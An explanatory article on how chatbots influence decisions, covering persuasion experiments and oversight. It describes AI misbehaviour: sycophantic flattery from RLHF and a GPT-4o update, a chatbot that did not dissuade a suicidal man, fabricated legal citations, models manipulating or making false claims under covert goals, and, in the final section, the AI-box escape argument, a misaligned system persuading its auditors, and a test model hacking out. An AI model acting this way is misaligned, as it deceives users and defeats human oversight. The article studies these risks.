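# How chatbots influence human decisions and wellbeing: contracts, court rulings and suicidal crises

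## How a chatbot can influence a decision

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly every widely used chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train to predict what comes next in large amounts of text and then train further to be a useful assistant. People ask chatbots what to believe, what to buy, whether to sign a contract, how to rule in a case and what to do in a crisis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. A person nearly always remains formally in charge of the decision, but that doesn't ensure that anyone checks the chatbot's answer. A judge can sign a ruling with a paragraph that nobody checked, and someone in crisis may be alone at night with nobody to consult.

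### From a language model to a chatbot

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run the model through billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's connections each time it makes a wrong prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not consistently answer questions.

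Chatbots learn how to respond during post-training, which ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers first train the base model to imitate ideal answers written by people or older models. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

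Developers build the model into a product with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access. Whoever deploys it usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. A shop can add its own system prompt to another company's model and present it as the shop's customer-service assistant. The same model can therefore give neutral help on one site and promote products on another, and the customer cannot tell from the chat window which it is doing.

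### How rewarding approval produces agreement

Some of the ratings come from people, who read two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score answers. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, rising from 50% when the scores are equal to nearly 100% when the gap is wide. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, those answers will tend to get higher scores.

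Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or goes against the user's interest. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developers optimise for reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

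Suppose a user has a date wrong, and the base model agrees with the mistake in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. Suppose also that the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher. The share of agreeing answers rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. A small preference for agreement can therefore make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it, if the training pressure is strong enough. If corrections score higher instead, more pressure reduces sycophancy. And if the base model almost never agrees with the mistake, training has little agreement to amplify.

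Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with the models. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40%, which is a large share of prompts on which to reward an error.

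There is only limited evidence that people prefer flattery and that chatbots learned it from them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded three large collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the widest gap, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the narrowest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user's claim was valid. Worryingly, though, when users made false claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while raters in a five-country project leaned slightly against it.

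The two papers are compatible, since the multiplication needs only a modest lean toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of agreement outside the training data. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot may therefore flatter users more simply because it has a record of who they are.

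In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it within days. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the clicks alone contributed. In its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that even an attempt to be supportive "can have unintended side effects".

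### Four routes to a decision

Influence on a decision can run along four routes, and one conversation may use several of them.

1. Supplying information: a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, and plans the move around the answer.
2. Arguing for a view: a campaign's chatbot makes the case for a ballot measure to an undecided voter.
3. Offering company and validation: a man describes a quarrel with his sister at midnight, and reads that he was in the right.
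4. Acting on the user's behalf: a traveller asks for a cheap flight, and the program picks one and pays for it.

People notice a chatbot's influence least when it comes through information, because looking something up does not feel like being influenced. Even help with wording can change people's views. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, people who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its opinions, and fewer than 30% detected the slant. A companion chatbot, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, may change how its user feels about a choice without ever recommending anything. However, a change in feelings does not always change a decision. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's overall personality changed how people felt about the chatbot but did not change their decisions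 about a donation.

Programs that act on a user's behalf, which developers call agents, take over part of the decision. For example, a traveller may see only the flight that the program booked, not the ones it rejected. The traveller then has a smaller role, approving the program's choice instead of choosing a flight.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and dependence

Influence is any change in what a person believes or does because of the conversation, whether or not anybody intended it. Persuasion is influence intended to produce such a change. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning some people to a persuasive conversation and others to a neutral one. The persuasion effect is the average difference between the two groups' views or actions afterwards. Dividing it by the usual spread of answers gives a standard deviation effect, which lets researchers compare studies that use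 different scales. An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone the researchers meant to treat, including people who never received the treatment.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as offering facts, reasons and evidence, and succeeding only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. It defines manipulation as deliberately getting around the listener's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead stresses that manipulation is often covert, so the target does not realise how or why their judgment is changing. Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A manipulative attempt wrongs its target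 even if it fails, and a successful one may or may not leave the target worse off.

The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a program. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues supplied the intent through a system prompt that gave the model a covert goal. OpenAI has described no such instruction behind GPT-4o's flattery, which it attributes to how it trained the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for unintended manipulative effects and acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Whether the influence was intended matters a great deal for assigning blame, though it may not matter much to someone who quits a job after a week of a chatbot's encouragement.

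Dependence describes a person's state over time, while the other terms describe what happens in a conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "emotional dependence" for intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought such as self-deception. A user can come to depend on a chatbot that never argues for anything, and then give its next suggestion too much weight.

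Influence is not bad in itself, since people consult a chatbot because they want the answer to make a difference. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, researchers instructed GPT-4 to argue people out of conspiracy theories. One participant believed that burning jet fuel could not have brought down the World Trade Center because it does not melt steel. The model's reply was that steel can fail without melting, since it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. This was persuasion toward a goal the researchers had chosen, but a good teacher would do the same. A sycophantic chatbot would have left the error uncorrected. Any safeguard that stops chatbots from changing people's minds would also stop them from correcting such errors.

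### Who checks the answer

Human supervision means that a person reviews, approves or can override a chatbot's output. The term covers very different arrangements.

Sometimes the supervisor is the provider, which monitors conversations mostly with software because it has hundreds of millions of users. A risk classifier flags messages or conversations that show likely signs of danger, such as suicidal ideation (thinking about, considering or planning suicide, as distinct from attempting it). The provider can then display a crisis line or send the conversation to its staff. Providers are well placed to see patterns across conversations, but not to know that a particular user is about to sign something. OpenAI's staff, for example, recognised the problem with the GPT-4o update about two days after it had reached all users.

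In other cases, a professional approves each output before it takes effect, as when a lawyer reads a draft or a doctor confirms a diagnosis. This person usually understands the stakes and has a reputation to lose. The known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. A professional who approves an output after reading it only for style has not usefully supervised it.

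Very often the user is the only person who checks a chatbot's answer. Users are poorly placed to notice errors, because people tend to ask about what they do not know. Sycophancy makes this worse, because an answer that confirms what the user already thought gives them no reason to look further.

How much a chatbot's answer is checked depends on the setting. A company that drafts a supply agreement with a chatbot will usually have a lawyer read it, while a tenant who pastes in a lease and asks whether to sign will usually have to rely on their own reading. Court rulings have the strongest checks on paper, because lawyers answer for what they file, opponents can challenge it, and a judge signs the result. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), a decision of a federal court in New York, described the lawyers' part as a "gatekeeping role". In a private late-night conversation, the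 only checks are the user's own judgment and perhaps a classifier running in the background. A user in crisis may be in no condition to judge the answers.

### From ELIZA to the cases of 2023

Private conversation is also the oldest of these settings. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searched a typed sentence for keywords, took the sentence apart by a rule attached to the keyword, and fitted the pieces into a reply. It could not supply facts, argue a case or take actions, so it could influence people only through the company it provided. Its effect on people still unsettled Weizenbaum. In his 1967 account, which *Weizenbaum's Secretary* reproduces, his secretary had watched him build the program and knew what it was, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. He had already noted that some people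 were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes his later claim that short exposures could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". These are the inventor's own anecdotes, and none describes a decision that anyone made because of ELIZA.

The first widely reported cases involving decisions came in 2023. At the end of January, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic boy's family did not have to pay fees for his care. He copied four questions to ChatGPT and its answers into the ruling. When asked whether the boy was exempt, ChatGPT began its answer with "Yes, that's correct" (Africanews, 2023). Juan David Gutiérrez, in Verfassungsblog's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023), counted about 29% of the ruling's text as ChatGPT's and found no trace of the checking that the ruling promised. The lower court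 had already decided for the boy, so the chatbot may not have changed the outcome. In Belgium, a father of two in his thirties who was deeply anxious about the climate died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot named Eliza. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, which relays reporting by the newspaper La Libre, says the chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts. His widow and his psychiatrist believe he would have lived if he had not talked to the chatbot, but this is not a court finding. In New York, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury filed a brief with fabricated citations, meaning cases or quotations that a chatbot has invented and that someone presents as real. The lawyer who signed the brief had read it for flow and grammar. The colleague who wrote it had asked ChatGPT for the cases. Judge Castel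 found in June that this colleague had searched for the full text of one case, failed to find it, and not told anyone.

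## Measuring how far a conversation changes views and actions

Nobody knows what the judge in Cartagena or the father in Belgium would have done without a chatbot, so the 2023 cases can't show how much the chatbots affected what they did. An experiment can estimate a chatbot's effect on a group of people, but not on any one of them. The largest experiments so far have been about politics, and others have studied sponsored recommendations and investment choices.

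### How to measure a persuasion effect

To test whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a higher minimum wage, researchers can randomly assign some people to a chatbot that argues for it and others to one that discusses something neutral, such as recycling. With enough people, the two groups start out nearly identical on average in age, politics, patience and everything else. Afterwards everyone answers the same questions, and the difference between the groups' average answers is the persuasion effect. Surveying only the persuaded group before and after the conversation wouldn't isolate this effect, because opinions drift between surveys anyway. Both groups spend several minutes typing to a machine, so the main remaining difference between them is the attempt to persuade.

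Comparing people who heard a chatbot argue for a higher wage with people who chatted about recycling can overstate the chatbot's effect in two ways. Only the first group can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some may give it for that reason. The persuasive chatbot may also annoy its firmest opponents into leaving the study, which would make it look more persuasive than it is. To check for this second problem, researchers compare dropout rates between the groups and test whether the result holds if they assume that everyone who left kept their old opinion.

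The size of an effect depends heavily on the scale. "Ten percentage points" can mean that the average person moved ten points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, or that ten more people in every hundred said yes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which a single persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a five-point scale. On a yes-or-no version of one of the questions, the same conversation moved 21 people in every hundred to the chatbot's side. Many people are near the middle of a scale, so a small shift can move a lot of them from one side to the other.

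To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers have to question participants again later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think felt warmer towards Republicans than a control group did. When 924 of the 1,104 participants answered again a week later, most of that effect had faded.

If a conversation affects only the people who have it, its effect across all users is the effect per conversation multiplied by the share of users who have it. A chatbot that persuades 20% of the people it argues with, but argues with only 1% of users, persuades 0.2% of all users. In most experiments that share is 100%, because researchers pay participants to have the conversation.

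### Training, facts and the loss of accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They instructed 19 language models to argue for fixed positions on 707 political issues and measured participants' agreement on a 0–100 scale. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

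The most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by 11.8 points compared with the control group. An August 2024 version shifted them by 8.6 points. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference most likely comes from OpenAI's later post-training. By comparison, the researchers' best-fitting line predicts a gain of only 1.6 points from ten times as much computing power in pre-training.

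Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply will shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. With two openly available models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It made the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a large company's best model. Training the models to imitate successful conversations added no measurable benefit.

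Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points of persuasion on average across three methods, all of which used people's stated views and two of which also used their demographic details. The chatbot's instructions mattered more. A chatbot told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners favour, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

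Many of the additional claims were wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, mostly with a model whose ratings they validated against professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. But when they told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

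The evidence suggests that falsehoods don't persuade better than truths. When the researchers instructed a large Llama model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers helped run the study, plausibly suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones. The errors would then result from the number of claims the model makes, though they still mislead people.

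Studies disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points and that a conversation with the model moved them by 3.6 points more. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on research in which neither long chats nor customised messages beat a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues agree about customisation, but they describe the earlier studies that found no advantage for conversation as smaller than theirs, which is a reason to lean towards their result.

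### Newer models and campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with something campaigns already use. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people on two American proposals, a $15 federal minimum wage and cheaper state-college tuition for immigrants without legal status. They counted the people who expressed any support for a proposal, so their percentage points refer to shares of people.

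In the first experiment, four models raised support for the tuition proposal by 20 points on average, while a 30–60 second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but their video displayed as a blank page. They substituted an estimate from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two samples, which gave 6 points for the video and 14 for the chatbots. The tuition result is therefore more reliable. Even in that comparison, the chatbot took much more of people's time than the video, writing about 600 words over seven turns. A campaign can also show a short video to people who would never open a chat.

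In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the most people (19 points), followed by GPT-5 (16), Gemini 3 (15) and Grok 4 (12). The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the ranking is more believable because Claude also came first in the earlier experiment and the order was the same for both proposals.

Chen and colleagues also reused, word for word, the instruction to supply facts that had worked so well in the UK. This time it made no difference on average, though it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 points and cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. The researchers also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Citing sources and giving numbers were not linked to opinion change. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, and less where it rebutted them. These links cannot show which tactic works, because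 the chatbot may be responding to whether the person has already been persuaded, urging action if they have and arguing if they haven't.

The finding that facts persuade does not hold for every model. The American experiments used newer models than the UK ones but covered only two issues rather than hundreds, and there is no good way yet to tell which difference matters.

### Signatures and donations

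Signing a petition takes more effort than changing an opinion on a survey. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 people in the UK the chance to sign a real petition after talking with a chatbot about one of eight causes, such as electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. To be counted as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and an email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim.

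In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had a neutral one. In the second, which used newer models and new strategies, the gap was 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. The effect on donations was smaller. Participants in the first experiment gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They also clicked a little more on a tedious task that raised money for it, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

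The researchers then asked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because with only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Comparing the individual strategies gives better evidence. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16 points, compared with 24 points for a chatbot free to combine all the techniques.

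Part of the explanation is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who already wants better conditions for pigs has little room to become more supportive, but may never have signed a petition. A test that measures only changes in opinion would miss the chatbot's effect on these people.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and these participants were paid for their attention, so we can't infer from this result whether a chatbot could get someone to vaccinate a child or change their vote.

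### Contests with expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran live contests to test whether skilled people could match a chatbot's persuasiveness. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, or £10 for the random crowd workers. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues.

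| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points on a 0–100 scale | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

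None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters.

Because the researchers assigned people at random to the slowed AI, this is strong evidence that the lead depends on how much the AI writes and how fast. It is weaker evidence that the lead depends on facts in particular, because the slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 but also had less room for everything else. The setup also put the humans at somewhat of a disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they had to persuade strangers by typing. A doorstep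 canvasser or a friend might do better.

People were bad at spotting errors, so they cannot be the main safeguard against a chatbot's mistakes. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

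### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered the opinion questions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

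The small effect that remains after half a year suggests that some people did change their views, because those who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to repeat it. But most of the effect disappears, which matters more for decisions made long after the conversation. A conversation in March may do little to change a vote in November, but a signature on a petition still counts after the signer loses enthusiasm.

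### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments ensure that the conversation takes place. Velez and colleagues instead studied what would happen if a company quietly changed the instructions of a chatbot that people were already using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

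- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 used the unmodified chatbot.
- 632 used the unmodified chatbot and then, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers chose basic income as the topic to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. In the hidden instruction, they told the chatbot to wait for such an opening, make the case in one or two sentences, and do this at most once per conversation.

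After eight weeks, the covert instruction had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the $1,500-a-month version of the policy, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert instruction would have shifted it by about 1 point, an estimate the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

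The obvious explanation is that many people never saw the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and some suggested conversation topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes that 40%. To estimate the effect on people who did meet the topic, divide by the share who met it:

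0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations per exposed user.

The 0.057 estimate assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never saw a mention of basic income. That could be wrong if, for example, the instruction also slanted the chatbot's answers about wages or taxes. Some of the change would then have happened among the 40% who saw no mention, and 0.057 would be too high. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the comparison groups was exposed, which is nearly right for arguments on the assigned side.

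Velez and colleagues use a stricter measure, because a mention of basic income is not always an argument for the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who encountered such an argument by 51 percentage points. This gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations per person reached, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.136. Their estimate requires the same assumption, and it also assumes that the instruction never prevented anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard.

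Either way, low exposure explains only a small part of the gap. If each exposed person had moved by 0.36, 60% exposure would have produced an average shift of about 0.22, more than six times what the researchers found. Low exposure alone would explain the result only if the chatbot had reached about 9% of the group.

The covert argument was therefore much weaker even when people received it. One reason is its length. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one, and they were part of a reply about something else. Timing probably also contributed, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert one's up to eight weeks after a mention. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for the topic in the day before the survey, the estimated effect per person reached was higher,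 at 0.14. But people chose when to have those conversations, so that figure is only suggestive.

In a separate paid survey, one open conversation with the same two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, so weak models do not explain why the covert arguments did not work. There is also no evidence that more covert arguments would have worked. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for them received more than twice as many as the third with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further.

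People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but also lose more users.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to ordinary use. The researchers made persuasion easier in some ways by paying people to hold ten conversations a week, picking an easy topic and steering users towards economics. Other conditions limited persuasion. The researchers changed only the system prompt and did no post-training for persuasion, which a company that owns its model could do, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Because the first result was so small, the researchers cancelled the second follow-up, so nobody knows whether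 the 0.034 lasted.

### How often people would have the conversation

If covert mentions do little and open arguments do a lot, the danger depends on how often people would willingly have an open political argument with a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. People rated openly persuasive contact as less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than informational contact, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They also rated contact by an AI worse in these same ways, whatever its purpose. But they were reacting to descriptions, and people do not always avoid what they disapprove of. In the US, persuasive intent did not clearly reduce people's stated willingness to take part.

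Voters may also start the conversation themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who discuss these subjects with Claude could be much higher, because one person can have many conversations. If election conversations were spread evenly among users, someone who had 50 conversations before polling day would have about a one in five chance of discussing elections or voting with Claude at least once. But these conversations are probably concentrated among politically engaged people, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

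None of these experiments isolates the case of voters who ask a chatbot for advice. These voters have invited the chatbot to talk about politics at length, which the covert chatbot could rarely do, and unlike the survey participants, they aren't paid to listen.

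## Judging the danger from more persuasive systems

A chatbot can change many people's opinions in ten minutes, though most of the change fades within months. In more alarming scenarios, an AI system talks its way past the people guarding it, or a government uses one to steer what a whole population believes. Nobody has seen either happen, so the best way to judge these scenarios is to list their assumptions and check how much evidence supports each one.

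### The AI-box argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out the oldest of these arguments in 2002. He was answering a proposal to keep a smarter-than-human AI on sealed hardware, where it could only exchange text with its programmers until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that because humans "are not secure," the AI would convince the programmers to let it out, however good the hardware was.

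His argument has three premises: the AI has a goal that escaping would serve, someone who talks to it has the power to let it out, and the AI can find words that would make that person want to. If all three hold, an AI that can only talk can still get its listeners to do anything they are able to do.

Yudkowsky tried out the last premise in a role-play. He played the AI, a sceptic played the gatekeeper, and they typed to each other for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. He could not offer real bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* records that he won both games in 2002 and lost two of three later ones.

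Both players had to keep the conversation secret, so that sceptics could not read it and decide that they would have resisted. As a result, nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games suggest that people who can't imagine being persuaded are sometimes wrong. But a gatekeeper who released a pretend AI lost only a few dollars, and someone guarding a real one would have much more reason to refuse.

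The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game also favour the AI in ways a real laboratory could avoid. A single gatekeeper has sole authority, can't consult friends and can't leave early, and the AI's player dictates the results of any test the gatekeeper runs. Changing who holds the authority makes a large difference. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard. If each of ten guards can release it alone, its chance of release is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If two particular guards must both agree, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. That calculation assumes the guards decide independently, which would not hold if the first guard to be convinced tried to persuade the other.

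### Who would use a persuasive system

In most later scenarios, people or organisations use the system for their own ends. Hackenburg and colleagues describe campaigns and lobbying firms whose better models let them beat rivals who have a stronger case, and scammers who no longer need to hire people to write to each target. A government could also use the system to persuade its own citizens or another country's voters.

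A company could also slant its own chatbot. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were too obvious to go unnoticed. The episode shows that a chatbot can push one claim across many unrelated conversations, but it does not show that users believed the claim.

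Hackenburg and colleagues also raise a modern version of the AI box, in which a misaligned system (one with goals its developers did not intend) persuades the people auditing it.

### Which assumptions have evidence

These scenarios require very different amounts of skill. Changing the minds of one voter in a hundred can decide a close election, while an AI in a box has to persuade a particular person who has resolved to refuse. There is good evidence that AI has the skill a close election requires. In live contests AI out-persuaded champion debaters, and 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of humans. However, about half of the opponents still did not support the position, on policy questions where they lost nothing by changing their minds. No experiment has come close to showing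 that a chatbot can talk almost anyone into almost anything. The AI's lead over the debaters also seems to come from how much it says, rather than from insight into people that humans lack.

The best-supported assumption is that these systems would have access to people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

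Chatbots also learn a lot about their users, but it is unclear how much this helps them persuade. Tailoring messages to the reader made little difference in the large UK experiments. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages written to fit a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive, and suggest that the results may differ because the researchers personalised in different ways. In the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues asked people who already used AI to bring over a summary their old chatbot had written about them, and the covert arguments still had little effect. None of these studies tested what a system could do with years of someone's private conversations.

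People and organisations have goals that persuasion would serve. The least certain assumption is that an AI would have such a goal of its own. When Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% of its replies about public policy still contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear. A model with a goal may therefore manipulate people without being told to, but the researchers supplied this goal, so the result doesn't show whether a model would have one of its own.

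There is better evidence that a model can do things its developer never authorised. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in 2026, the model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The model got out by hacking, which suggests that an isolated AI may not need to persuade anyone to release it.

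### Objections and replies

The objection that people have little attention to spare, and that a chatbot can't force them to listen, applies mainly to topics the user did not choose. The weak effect of eight weeks of covert arguments is good evidence for the objection. Earlier in the same project, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions to give some of them a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version raised opinions of social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject is already attending to it, and so is an auditor whose job is to read what the system writes.

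Listeners also discount the claims of a speaker who stands to gain, which is why buyers give little weight to a car dealer's praise for a car. They can do this only if they know about the speaker's interest, and a hidden system prompt conceals it. A chatbot that openly argues for one side, as in the conversation about basic income, can still persuade many people, so listeners do not seem to discount its arguments much.

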